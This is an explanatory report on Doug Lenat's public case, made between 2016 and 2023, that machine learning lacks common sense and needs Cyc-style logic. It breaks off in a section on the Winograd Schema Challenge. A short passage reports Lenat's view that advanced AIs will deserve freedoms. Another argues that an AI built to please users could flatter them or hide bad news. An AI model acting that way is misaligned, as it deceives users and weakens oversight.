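# Doug Lenat's public arguments about machine learning and common sense, 2016 to 2023

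## Lenat, Cyc and the public record

Doug Lenat (1950–2023) was an American computer scientist who spent almost forty years on one project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia", pronounced "psych"). Beginning in 1984, he and his staff wrote down common sense, the everyday knowledge that people assume others have, as statements in formal logic that a computer could reason with. The resulting program is also called Cyc. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram (2023) saw the project as a direct continuation of what Aristotle and Leibniz had attempted with logic.

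Lenat said little in public for much of that time, but between 2016 and 2023 he made one central argument in a series of essays, talks and interviews. He said that machine learning, the method behind almost all current AI, gives only the appearance of understanding, and that an AI people can trust with serious decisions will have to combine it with explicit reasoning of the kind Cyc does.

### Symbolic AI and machine learning

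Symbolic AI works by applying rules to explicit statements. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, describes it as machines manipulating "explicit verbal-like representations." In *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, a webinar for petroleum engineers, Lenat (2018) used the example of working out who was Prime Minister of the United Kingdom when Theresa May was born. One stored statement is that May was born in October 1956, and another is that Anthony Eden was in office from 1955 to 1957. The rule linking them is that whoever's term covers a date held the office on that date. The program concludes that Eden was Prime Minister when May was born, although nobody entered that fact, and a person who doubts the answer can check each step. However, somebody has to supply the statements and the rules.

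Machine learning starts from examples instead. In the same webinar, Lenat described how a program might learn to tell pictures of arches from pictures of other things. It first reduces each picture to numbers that measure features such as edges, corners and patches of even color. With *n* features, every picture becomes a point in an *n*-dimensional space. If people have labeled the examples, the program learns which region holds the arches; without labels, it looks for clusters. It classifies a new picture as an arch if the picture's point falls in the arch region. The program contains no statement of what an arch is. A symbolic program given the same pictures would build a description, for instance that one block rests on two uprights. It would loosen the description to fit further examples and add a constraint, such as a gap between the uprights, to rule out a near miss.

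Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are machine learning systems trained on text. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, treat them and Cyc as opposite extremes. A language model trains automatically and quickly on an enormous body of writing, while Cyc's staff identified useful statements one at a time, wrote each in logic and checked it before adding it.

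### What Cyc consists of

Lenat founded the company Cycorp to develop Cyc. According to the abstract in Cycorp's *Doug Lenat Gave Keynote at GOTO Chicago 2019*, Cyc consists of a formal language, a knowledge base of rules hand-written in that language, and a program, called an inference engine, that chains the rules together to reach conclusions.

Lenat's word for a single entry in the knowledge base was "assertion." One that he liked to show audiences says that parents love their children. In standard logical notation it comes out as

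∀P ∀C: (isa(P, Person) ∧ children(P, C)) ⇒ loves(P, C)

or, for any P and C, if P is a person and C is a child of P, then P loves C. To the machine "loves" is just a label. It gets whatever meaning it has from the other assertions in which it appears. The assertion is also false of some parents, and Cyc allows for that by treating nearly everything it holds as true by default and open to exceptions. This is why Lenat resisted the word "fact" when he spoke to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat*, the longest interview of his last years. Facts in the ordinary sense, he said, could stay in Wikipedia or a database for Cyc to look up. What he wanted written down were the rules of thumb that help to make sense of them.

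### The brick wall and the million assertions

Lenat was already well known when he started. His doctoral work at Stanford, on a program that looked for interesting new mathematical concepts, won him a major prize for young AI researchers in 1977. He then taught computer science there, and he and his colleagues built language programs, robots and expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that these projects repeatedly produced early results impressive enough for a journal article, then hit a "brick wall" because the programs had no general knowledge of the world. He compared them to a dog that fetches the morning paper with no idea what a newspaper is.

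If missing knowledge was the obstacle, somebody could try writing it down, provided there was not too much of it. Early in 1984 Lenat gathered about half a dozen people at Stanford, including the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay, to estimate how much there was. Lenat expected wild disagreement, but he recalled that everyone arrived at about a million assertions, by different routes. One person multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of things a program would need to be told about each. Another counted the statements needed to capture everything in a short encyclopedia article on grebes, a kind of waterbird, and multiplied by the number of articles.

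A third estimate assumed that a person can commit one item to long-term memory every 30 seconds. At that rate, a million items take about 8,300 hours, or roughly 2.3 hours a day over the first ten years of life, so a ten-year-old could plausibly have stored a million things. But the total depends on the assumed hours of learning, and a child who learned at the same rate for twelve waking hours a day would have stored more than five million items by the age of ten. The other two estimates also rely on guessed multipliers, so the agreement of all three on a million is weaker evidence than it seems.

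A million looked feasible. Lenat estimated that the work would take one person one or two centuries, which was far too much for a professor with a few graduate students but well within reach of a large team. He planned to do it with Kay at Atari's research laboratory, but the plan failed when the video game business slumped. American alarm at Japan's "fifth generation" program, a national push in computing and AI, revived the idea. In 1982, according to Stanford Magazine, American technology companies responded to the program by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Lenat moved to its base in Austin, Texas, in 1984, and Cyc stayed at MCC until Cycorp became a separate company in 1994.

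Lenat told the story of his recruitment in two ways. In 2019, on the podcast Voices in AI, he said that MCC's head, Admiral Bob Inman, had warned him that the job would take a few thousand person-years and that even in Austin he would barely live to see it finished. In 2021, he told Fridman that the job was expected to take person-centuries and that Inman had promised it would be done in a few years. The second version fits the estimates of 1984 better, and the figure of a few thousand person-years seems to date from later.

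Lenat said the team took five or six years to see that they were off by a factor of ten. He came to think the true number of assertions was in the tens of millions, even with each one made as general as possible.

### Size and cost

In 2017, Lenat's *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* put the contents of Cyc at 15 million items. By the spring of 2019, his slides for a conference keynote, *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, gave a figure of 24.5 million assertions, built over 35 years with 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is about $8 and ten minutes of work per assertion.

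These are all Lenat's own numbers, and because Cyc is proprietary, his audiences had to take them largely on trust. They are also not fully consistent. The figure of 24.5 million was already on his slides for the petroleum engineers in February 2018, at most about a year after he had written 15 million. His 2019 totals imply an average of about 12,000 assertions per person-year. At that pace the extra 9.5 million would have taken nearly 800 person-years, and he put his full-time team at about 50 people. More likely he was counting different things, or one of the totals was old. In the 2019 keynote Lenat combined all the labor into one figure, but in 2018 he had split it into 1,000 person-years by his own organization, costing $120 million, and another 1,000 by collaborators, which he valued at $100 million on one slide and $80 million on the next.

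Taken at face value, the totals show that Lenat's original plan was about right on the speed of the work but badly underestimated the amount. The plan called for a million assertions in one or two person-centuries, or 5,000 to 10,000 per person-year. The team beat that rate, even though Lenat estimated that close to half its effort went into making the inference engine faster rather than writing assertions.

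### Essays, talks and interviews, 2016 to 2023

Lenat made his public case in these places, in order as far as the dates allow:

- March 14, 2016: MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market, and quoted Lenat on the difference between excelling at Go and holding conversations on which lives depend.
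- 2017: In his column for the online magazine Cognitive World, Lenat described trying and failing to get Google to tell him, in one question, how tall the President was when Donald Trump was born.
- February 7, 2018: In the petroleum engineers' webinar he set statistics beside logic and showed rules about oil wells written in Cyc's language.
- Before July 3, 2019: The first of two essays for Forbes, Lenat's *Not Good As Gold*, likened current AI to a person with no working left brain hemisphere whom we are about to put in charge of our savings and our missile defenses.
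- April 30, 2019: At GOTO Chicago, a conference for software developers, he gave a keynote on when machine learning struggles and how logic could help it.
- By June 2019: Voices in AI's *Episode 89* (2019) was an hour's conversation with the host, Byron Reese, that ran from suitcases and common sense to whether machines could be conscious.
- July 3, 2019: The second Forbes essay, Lenat's *What AI Can Learn From Romeo & Juliet*, proposed renaming deep learning systems "Artificial Animal Intelligences."
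- September 2021: Lenat talked to the computer scientist Lex Fridman for nearly three hours, and went through Cyc's history and inner workings in more detail than anywhere else on this list.
- July 31, 2023: The paper with Marcus set out what a trustworthy AI should be able to do and how Cyc and language models might be combined.

The reference list of the 2023 paper gives the exact date of the second Forbes essay. Cycorp's website gives no date for the first, but in the second Lenat refers back to it as his last Forbes article, which establishes their order. The site carries only the opening of each essay, so this report's descriptions of both are based on those openings.

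Lenat addressed almost all of this to engineers, software developers, business readers and podcast listeners rather than to AI researchers, and he argued mostly through anecdotes and worked examples. Only the last item is a research paper. It also relies on examples and on Cyc's design, and it includes no measured comparison between Cyc and a language model.

### Why he spoke up late

Cycorp's long silence was deliberate. Lenat told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company kept "a very low profile." It published little, sent people to few conferences and did not play what he called the academic game. On Voices in AI he traced the habit to Ed Feigenbaum, an older colleague at Stanford, who had taught him that a career has room for one, two or perhaps three big projects and that anyone who finds one should stay with it until it is done. As a result, he admitted to Fridman, people knew Cyc from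 decades-old papers or from what others had told them.

Lenat gave Fridman two reasons for changing course. The first was his age: he had turned 70, his friends and mentors were dying, and he was not going to get another 37 years. He now wanted Cyc to have an impact in "two, three, five years," though he had once been content to roll his eyes and wait for the world to catch up. The second was that Cyc had become large enough for outsiders to help it grow, such as retirees and people with spare time during the pandemic.

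Lenat said that almost all of Cycorp's income had come from government five years before the Fridman interview, and that virtually all of it came from companies by the time of the interview. That shift roughly coincides with the start of his public campaign. His long work on Cyc suggests that he believed what he was saying, but he also had a financial interest as chief executive of the company that sold the remedy he recommended.

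In 2016, MIT Technology Review quoted Lenat on "the doneness of Cyc." He described it as more or less done in 2018, nearing completion in 2019, and about at the end of the process in 2021. In the 2021 interview, however, he acknowledged that what remained for Cyc to learn on its own might be the final 2 percent or the final 99 percent.

Lenat died on August 31, 2023, a little under two years after the Fridman interview and one month after his paper with Marcus came out. Marcus recalled that Lenat, in one of his last emails, had pleaded for the paper to be published as soon as possible.

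## Brittleness and the lack of understanding

The title of *Not Good As Gold* is a pun on Au, the chemical symbol for gold and Lenat's abbreviation for "artificial understanding," which he thought current AI lacked. He argued, roughly, that AI programs have trouble with abstract reasoning that takes several steps. Unfamiliar and unexpected situations require such reasoning, so the programs are brittle, meaning they fail badly on cases unlike the ones their makers prepared them for. Such situations arise in medicine, money, driving and missile defense, and Lenat considered it dangerous that we were "hurtling" toward letting these programs make real-time decisions in all four.

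The claim that AI cannot reason over several steps was about the programs of 2019, and better programs could make it false. Lenat also assumed that a system needs such reasoning to handle unfamiliar situations safely, which is less certain than it sounds. However, he objected to giving AI the authority to make decisions, not to every use of it. He told Voices in AI that shallow answers from an assistant such as Alexa were fine as long as the person asking realized that it did not really understand the question.

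### Layers of support

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat compared understanding to the ground under one's feet, which holds because there is more ground below it and eventually rock. A person who gives a right answer can usually say why it is right and how it might be wrong. A small child who keeps asking "why?" will eventually reach the bottom, but only after many layers of explanation. People rarely need the lower layers until something unexpected happens.

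Lenat's example was a recent drive with his wife. An overfilled trash truck ahead of them burst open and scattered bags across the road. With cars all around, they had a split second to choose between braking hard, swerving and driving over whatever was in front of them. The large trash bag straight ahead could have held almost anything and was probably unsafe to hit. The bags to the left came from a fast food restaurant and would contain styrofoam and leftovers, so the Lenats drove over those. Lenat said a small set of rules might cover 99 percent of driving, but there was "almost no telling" which pieces of knowledge the other 1 percent would require.

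The story shows that odd bits of knowledge can matter on the road. It is weaker evidence for step-by-step reasoning, because the Lenats had no time to reason that way. Lenat described the chain of inferences afterwards, and he himself distrusted people's accounts of their fast, perceptual skills. On Voices in AI he recalled that another AI researcher, Bill Woods, had asked people how they understood speech and built a program on their answers. The program was "a complete flop," because people had made up their explanations. A car might also get past the bags without knowing what was in them, by following the truck at a greater distance, watching every lane at once and braking sooner.

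### Poison and liquor stores

Lenat gave Fridman two examples of programs without those layers. In one, somebody gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a story about a person plotting a poisoning and asks for the next sentence. GPT-3 generates a sentence in which the plotter drinks the poison. In the other, somebody asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, where to get help with an alcohol problem, and Siri lists seven nearby liquor stores.

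Neither story seems to have a published source in the form Lenat told it, but researchers have recorded similar cases. Marcus and Davis (2020) published the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You sniff it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When the added ingredient was bleach, GPT-3 on the same setting wrote that the drinker ended up in the hospital, which is reasonable. The sniffing and the bad cold make the story sound like a poisoning, and GPT-3's continuation apparently reflected that resemblance rather than the properties of grape juice.

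Another test question was how many potential jurors remain if a court calls 60 and releases 38. GPT-3 gave the right answer, 22. With one extra space at the end of the prompt, it answered 12 and then produced nonsense.

Marcus and Davis designed these tests to be hard, threw out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 had already handled sensibly, and did not offer the rest as a fair sample. Even so, GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16, and some of the successes required more than one step of inference. In one story, a hotel keeper warns a walker that Gloucester, the town with the huge Masonic lodge, is too far. The walker later looks up and sees a lodge. GPT-3's answer was that the walker was in Gloucester and had gone too far. A follow-up, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), found only a slight improvement under strict grading.

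The nearest match to the Siri story comes from Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020), in *Responses to addiction help-seeking from Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, and Bixby*. In January 2019 they put 14 requests beginning "help me quit" to each of the five assistants. Only four of the 70 attempts produced a definite answer, and none of those four concerned alcohol. When they said "help me quit pot," Siri suggested a local marijuana retailer. Lenat's anecdote is therefore believable, though the assistants' failures were usually useless replies rather than harmful ones. But it is an awkward example to use against machine learning, because voice assistants of that period relied heavily on hand-written rules to choose their replies.

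### When 90 percent is not enough

Lenat accepted that such programs might be right most of the time. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that being right 90 percent of the time is "fantastic" for a search engine. But he considered an error rate of 10 percent, or even 1 percent, unacceptable when the goal is to save a sick child or to drive for 10,000 hours without a fatal accident.

Errors also build up over a chain of reasoning. If each step is independently right 99 percent of the time, every step in a 20-step chain is right only about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 90 percent per step, the figure falls to 12 percent. In his 2019 keynote slides, Lenat listed the fact that 10,000-step proofs are still valid as a strength of logic. But a valid proof guarantees a true conclusion only if all its premises are true, and Cyc's premises are mostly rules of thumb. If a proof uses 20 independent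 premises that each hold 99 percent of the time, the chance that they all hold is again about 82 percent.

His standard also leaves out the alternative, a doctor who makes mistakes too. The parents of the sick child should reject a program with a 1 percent error rate only if somebody else makes fewer mistakes.

### Brittle logic

Lenat did not think brittleness was unique to machine learning. He told Voices in AI that the AI systems of the 1970s came in the same two kinds as today's, and that both were "extremely brittle." A program might be better than anyone in the world at identifying which kind of meningitis a patient had. But if you entered a description of your rusted-out old car, it would diagnose the car with a kind of meningitis, because nobody had programmed in the fact that inanimate objects don't get human diseases.

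The keynote slides make the same point with a skin-disease program. It asks whether there are spots on the body, what color they are and whether the trunk has more of them, then concludes with 92.71 percent confidence that the patient has measles. Lenat also showed ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s imitation of a psychotherapist, which picks out a key word and builds a reply around it. When a patient mentions that his dog's mother has died, ELIZA asks him to say more about his own mother. Lenat described these programs as "Veneer of intelligence, not intelligence."

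Lenat's proposed cure was general knowledge, and he used logic to store and apply it. A program can reason flawlessly and still make mistakes about cars if it knows nothing about them. A machine learning system might therefore stop making such mistakes if it picked up enough general knowledge from text, and current chatbots easily recognize that a car cannot catch meningitis.

### Lenat's tests of intelligence

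Fridman asked Lenat what test would convince him that a machine was intelligent. Lenat thought Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, was a reasonable test but that using it as the only one was harmful. He wanted a battery of tests to check how many "why?" questions in a row the system could answer, whether it could argue both sides of a proposition convincingly, and whether it avoided mistakes that no sane person would make.

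Lenat's slides show Cyc listing arguments for and against the Basque separatist group ETA having bombed the Madrid trains in 2004. The arguments for were that ETA tended to attack near national elections and was responsible for 75 percent of terrorist attacks in Spain over 30 years. The arguments against were that ETA usually gave a few minutes' warning, generally took responsibility for its attacks and had denied this one. Today's language models can produce lists like these on almost any subject and will keep answering "why?" as long as someone asks, but the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

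Lenat illustrated inhuman mistakes with Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Asked for a 16th-century Italian politician, he said, it had answered Ronald Reagan. Most Americans would not know the right answer, but they know that Reagan lived recently. The Reagan answer, too, seems to lack a published source. Watson's famous mistake was answering Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities," when the right answer was Chicago. According to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, David Ferrucci of IBM explained that category names "only weakly suggest" the expected answer, so Watson tended to give them less weight. Watson still finished that game with $35,734, against $10,800 and $4,800 for the two champions.

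A machine can evidently make mistakes no sane person would make and still beat the best people. Later in the same interview, Lenat even said he expected human-level AI to make some mistakes people wouldn't, and hoped it would notice things people miss. The better objection to inhuman mistakes is the practical one that people have trouble guarding against errors they would never think of.

These tests reflect a disagreement about what understanding is. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, distinguishes accounts based on what a system can do from accounts based on its inner structure. It describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83 percent of the time. The other calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and is right 76 percent of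 the time. Someone who judges by performance will say the first program understands falling better, while someone who judges by inner structure will choose the second.

Lenat's phrase "veneer of intelligence" implies that inner structure is what matters, yet all his tests measure performance. He was willing to judge consciousness by behavior alone, and told Fridman that a program with all the responses of a conscious being deserved to be called conscious. It is hard to see why understanding should be judged differently. His position makes more sense as a prediction that a system without explicit layers of knowledge will eventually fail the tests. Researchers can also investigate the inner structure of machine learning systems. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often interpret structures they detect in trained systems as "world models."

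### The danger Lenat had in mind

Lenat feared that people would hand serious decisions to programs that did not understand what they were doing. He dismissed fears that AI would become too capable. In the first Forbes essay, he promised not to write another "Oh, woe is us!" article like those by Henry Kissinger, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whom he sarcastically called "uniquely qualified AI researchers."

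Lenat expected very capable AI to make people smarter. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that everyone would have a lifelong assistant to point out fallacies and contradictions in their thinking, and that this would raise human intelligence more than anything since the invention of language. He also thought that general AIs would one day deserve the same freedoms as people, after a short period as "indentured servants." Cyc had once found that everyone else allowed to change its knowledge base was a person, and when it asked whether it was a person too, the staff had to tell it that it was not.

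Two years earlier, on Voices in AI, he had been more cautious about rights. He told a story about a Minsky program that did nothing except ask the computer operator for more time, so a machine's pleading need not mean much. He pointed out that switching off an AI does not kill it if somebody has a backup copy.

Hawking had put the opposing case in 2015: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." On this view, the danger is a system that is extremely good at achieving goals that conflict with ours. Common sense would keep such a system from taking an instruction too literally, but it would not ensure that the system shared people's goals, and a better understanding of people will make the system better at outmaneuvering them.

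Lenat only briefly discussed the risk that an AI system could have the wrong goals. He told Fridman that designers could build in the motivation to obey users and make them happy. For people who worry about wrong goals, that is the hard part, since a system could also make users happy by flattering them or hiding bad news. The danger Lenat described and the danger of wrong goals could both be real, and his joke about Kissinger, Hawking and Musk does not address the second.

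### Half a brain

Talking with Fridman, Lenat extended the Forbes essay's image of the missing left hemisphere. He compared machine learning to the right hemisphere, which recognizes patterns, and reasoning like Cyc's to the left, which he described as sitting back, puffing on a pipe and asking why something might be true. He matched these with fast and slow thinking, a distinction popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

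In his 2011 book on the two systems, Kahneman described them as fictitious characters and said that neither had a home in any one part of the brain. Lenat's hemisphere metaphor also fits the anatomy poorly. In most people the left hemisphere handles most of speech and grammar, which are usually fast and effortless, while deliberate reasoning uses both hemispheres. An adult who lost the left hemisphere would have trouble mainly with language, which is what today's chatbots do best. Lenat did say that he was speaking metaphorically, and his case for combining quick pattern recognition with slower reasoning does not depend on where either happens in the brain.

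### Reasoning and brittleness since 2019

The claim that AI cannot reason abstractly over several steps was false as a general statement by the summer of 2025. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The problems were new, so the systems could not have memorized the answers. Both were machine learning systems with no hand-written store of common sense, and their developers had trained them to work through a problem at length before answering.

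Brittleness has lasted longer. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could gradually make harder. One model solved a 31-move version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, perhaps because its training included few examples of that size. That model is now old, but in 2026 Chen and colleagues still wrote that AI systems regularly fail in ways that suggest a gap between matching surface patterns and deeper understanding. They added that people often discover the problem only after a serious failure in a field such as healthcare or law. This is a judgment rather than a count of failures, but if it is right, poor reasoning was only part of the cause of brittleness, because reasoning has improved enormously and strange failures continue.

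### Driverless cars

Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that truly autonomous vehicles were further off than most people thought, though he gave no date. He thought driving was far more complex than controlling the car, and he expected the press and the public to seize on every failure, even if the cars prevented more deaths than they caused. He recalled that while he was at a conference in Japan in 1987, a despondent factory worker killed himself by climbing into a machine, and the front pages reported, in effect, that a robot had killed a worker.

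When Lenat said this, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in the suburbs of Phoenix. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several American cities. Waymo's own researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars drove only in areas that Waymo had mapped, and remote staff could advise them in confusing situations, so people still supplied some of the common sense.

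In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, had the kind of accident Lenat feared. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits that month, partly because regulators accused it of withholding video of the dragging, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024. A human driver who had just hit someone would have known to check where she was before moving the car. Even so, Waymo's figures suggest that cars driven by machine learning can be much safer than human drivers without the store of common sense that Lenat thought they needed.

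## Common sense and the language needed to state it

Lenat built Cyc on the claim that readers understand ordinary sentences only because they supply most of what the writer left out. In his 2017 column, he compared this unstated knowledge to the lower 99 percent of an iceberg. He also claimed that a computer can use it properly only if somebody states it in a formal language about as expressive as English.

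### Who stole whose lunch

Lenat's main example was "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch." Readers take this to mean that Sam stole Fred's lunch. Some linguists, he wrote, would attribute that reading to grammar, since Sam is the name closest to "he." Lenat then changed "because" to "so," and readers now take the sentence to mean that Fred stole Sam's lunch. The names and pronouns come in the same order in both versions, so a rule that "he" always means the nearest name, or always means the subject of the sentence, gets one version wrong.

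A rule based only on the connecting word doesn't always identify "he" correctly. A rule that "he" is Sam after "because" and Fred after "so" gets both lunch sentences right, but it fails on "Fred was mad at Sam because he had to eat alone," where "he" is Fred. Knowledge about people is enough to interpret all three sentences. Lenat's column mentions a rule in Cyc that if you find out someone stole something of yours, you are likely to be mad at them. Given that rule, the "because" version of the lunch sentence makes sense only if Fred was the victim. The "so" version needs another rule, that angry people sometimes retaliate.

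Lenat then continued the story: "So he stole his lunch. Their teacher just sighed." Readers conclude, without being told, that Fred and Sam are classmates, that they brought their lunches to school and that they have done this kind of thing before.

Single words can also be ambiguous. Lenat told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Cyc distinguishes about 75 meanings of "in." Coffee is in a cup in a different sense than a person is in a jacket. If you turn the cup upside down, the coffee falls out, but the sugar dissolved in it stays in the coffee.

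### How tall was the President?

Some questions require several facts in the right order. When Lenat asked Google how tall the President was when Donald Trump was born, he got 37 million results and, as far as he could see, no answer. He found it in three steps:

1. Trump was born on June 14, 1946.
2. The President on that date was Harry S. Truman.
3. Truman, according to Google, was 5 feet 6 inches tall.

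Lenat wanted to know the height of whoever was president on the day Trump was born, which in functional notation is height(presidentOn(birthDate(Trump))). Google had all three facts, but Lenat had to plan the search himself, looking up the birth date first, then the president, then the height. He admitted that years of using search engines had trained him never to ask such a question.

Most references give Truman's height as about 5 feet 9 inches, so although Lenat's steps were sound, they apparently led to a wrong answer because the last fact was wrong. Today's chatbots can answer the original question in a single reply.

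### Collecting what nobody writes down

Cycorp could not simply copy common sense out of books. Lenat (1995) had already described it as knowledge so basic that stating it to another person would probably confuse or insult them. As an example, he told Fridman that a web search finds more mentions of water flowing uphill than downhill. People write about water flowing uphill as a metaphor for something unlikely, but have no reason to mention that it flows downhill.

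His staff therefore took almost any piece of text and asked what the writer had assumed. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Replacing "head" with "roof" makes "its" refer to the barn. The writer relied on readers to know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads. The staff would generalize the fact about horses to "animals have heads" and add that an animal normally has only one, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

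They also asked what must have happened between two sentences. If Fred Smith robs a bank in one sentence and gets 20 years in prison in the next, readers assume that the police caught him and a court convicted him. A third sentence can then mention "the judge" without introduction.

The staff also found tabloids useful. They would read a headline about a B-17 bomber landing on the moon and ask what they knew that made it silly. One issue of the *Weekly World News* had an article about a sighting of an aging Elvis Presley and another about people who had seen his ghost. At least one article had to be wrong, because a person can't be alive and dead at the same time.

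Cyc's staff had to make each assertion as general as they could, or they would never have finished. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing form about 50 million pairs. Instead of writing a statement like "no mouse is a moose" for each pair, the staff gave Cyc one rule, which is to assume that two biological groups don't overlap unless one is known to belong to the other.

It is also easy to generalize wrongly. Lenat and Marcus suggest that "different horses don't share a leg" generalizes well to "different physical objects don't share physical parts," but a car and its engine are different physical objects that share pistons.

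### What Juliet expects Romeo to believe

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between two things, such as "Wilma is Fred's wife." Lenat told Voices in AI that this was like writing in three- or four-word sentences, and asked the host to imagine *Romeo and Juliet* rewritten that way.

The slides for his 2019 keynote contain a question about the play that such sentences handle badly. When Juliet drinks the potion that makes her seem dead, does she believe that Romeo will believe she is alive until she wakes? She does, because Friar Laurence has promised to write to Romeo about the plan. The letter never arrives, and Romeo kills himself because he thinks she is dead. Her expectation can be written as

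Believes(Juliet, t₀, ∀t: (t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁) ⇒ Believes(Romeo, t, Alive(Juliet, t)))

Here t₀ is the moment when Juliet drinks the potion, and t₁ is the moment when she wakes. Believes(x, t, p) means that person x believes statement p at time t, and Alive(Juliet, t) means that Juliet is alive at time t. The symbol ∀t means "for every time t," ≤ means "no later than," and ⇒ means "if the part before this is true, so is the part after it." The whole formula means that when Juliet drinks the potion, she believes that at every moment until she wakes, Romeo will believe she is alive.

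The last slot in "Believes" holds a whole statement, which can contain another "Believes." A plain knowledge graph has no such slot, because its links connect things, not other links. Someone could add "Juliet is alive" to the graph as a separate fact, but the graph wouldn't show who believes it. If they also add "Juliet is dead" to record what Romeo later believes, the graph contradicts itself. The graph also can't express "at every moment until she wakes," because it has no variables.

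Cyc started in 1984 with something close to a knowledge graph. Lenat told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his staff went "kicking and screaming" to richer languages. They moved first to first-order logic, which has variables, and eventually to higher-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties and relations. Lenat used the term "higher-order logic" broadly, to cover statements about beliefs and about other statements.

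### Statements as objects

There is a well-known way around the problem, which is to give each statement a name. A named statement is just another thing, so links can point to it. Juliet's expectation then becomes three small clusters of links:

- S1: about → Juliet; property → alive; from → t₀; until → t₁
- S2: believer → Romeo; content → S1
- S3: believer → Juliet; content → S2; time → t₀

Every link connects two things, and the graph does not imply that S1 is true. First-order logic can do more with named statements because its variables can stand for them. For example, it can express the rule that anyone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q.

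In 2005, researchers translated about 90 percent of Cyc's ontology (its concepts and the rules about them) into first-order logic. They concluded that higher-order logic was not essential for representing common sense, though it made reasoning more efficient.

So Lenat was wrong if he meant that simpler languages cannot represent nested beliefs at all. He partly conceded this on Voices in AI, where he said that rewriting the play in tiny sentences was probably possible in theory. He had a stronger case that reasoning with nested beliefs requires a more expressive language. Like "loves" in Cyc's rule about parents, "believer" and "content" are only labels until somebody supplies rules for using them, such as the rule that people act on what they believe even when it is false. A plain knowledge graph cannot express such rules, so anyone who adds them is building a more expressive language on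 top of it.

### Speed and contexts

The more a language can express, the longer a program tends to take to reason in it. In 2017 Lenat said that starting with a simple, fast language and then extending it was like trying to reach the moon by building taller and taller towers. He preferred to start with a fully expressive language and then make reasoning in it faster.

Cyc therefore states its knowledge in one clean language, CycL, and stores extra copies of that knowledge in forms that suit specialized reasoning programs. It had 20 such programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus. One of them handles chains of locations. If somebody asks whether Austin is in the Milky Way, it looks up an answer it has worked out in advance, instead of going from city to state to country to planet. Another balances chemical equations. The programs work on a problem in turn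 until they solve it or run out of time.

Cyc backed up its specialized reasoners with a general theorem prover that could in principle use any assertion. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat said that more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached the prover, and that he and his staff had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. His 2019 slides still listed it as part of the inference engine. Without it, even a perfectly expressed assertion has no effect in Cyc if none of the specialized reasoners can use it.

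Lenat also had to give up on making all of Cyc consistent. In standard logic, a single contradiction allows a program to prove anything, so builders of older systems had tried to avoid contradictions. He told Fridman that his team took about five years to accept that this was hopeless for common sense. They divided Cyc into contexts, each more or less consistent, much as people treat the ground around them as flat although the Earth is round. Cyc's *Star Wars* context can include several Jedi even though its real-world context has none. A context can also hold one person's beliefs, so Cyc can represent Romeo's belief that Juliet is dead although she is alive.

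Contexts save a lot of repetition, because whatever is true in Texas is generally true in Austin. But someone also has to write rules for which conclusions can move from one context to another.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a program that starts with too little knowledge never becomes an effective learner, so his staff wrote a large core of knowledge by hand. Interpreting pronouns turned out to be a good test of whether this work was necessary.

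In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentence pairs much like Lenat's. The original pair comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because they "feared" violence in one version and because they "advocated" violence in the other. Changing the verb changes who "they" refers to, so a program that relies on word order alone would on average get only half the answers right, while people get about 95 percent right.

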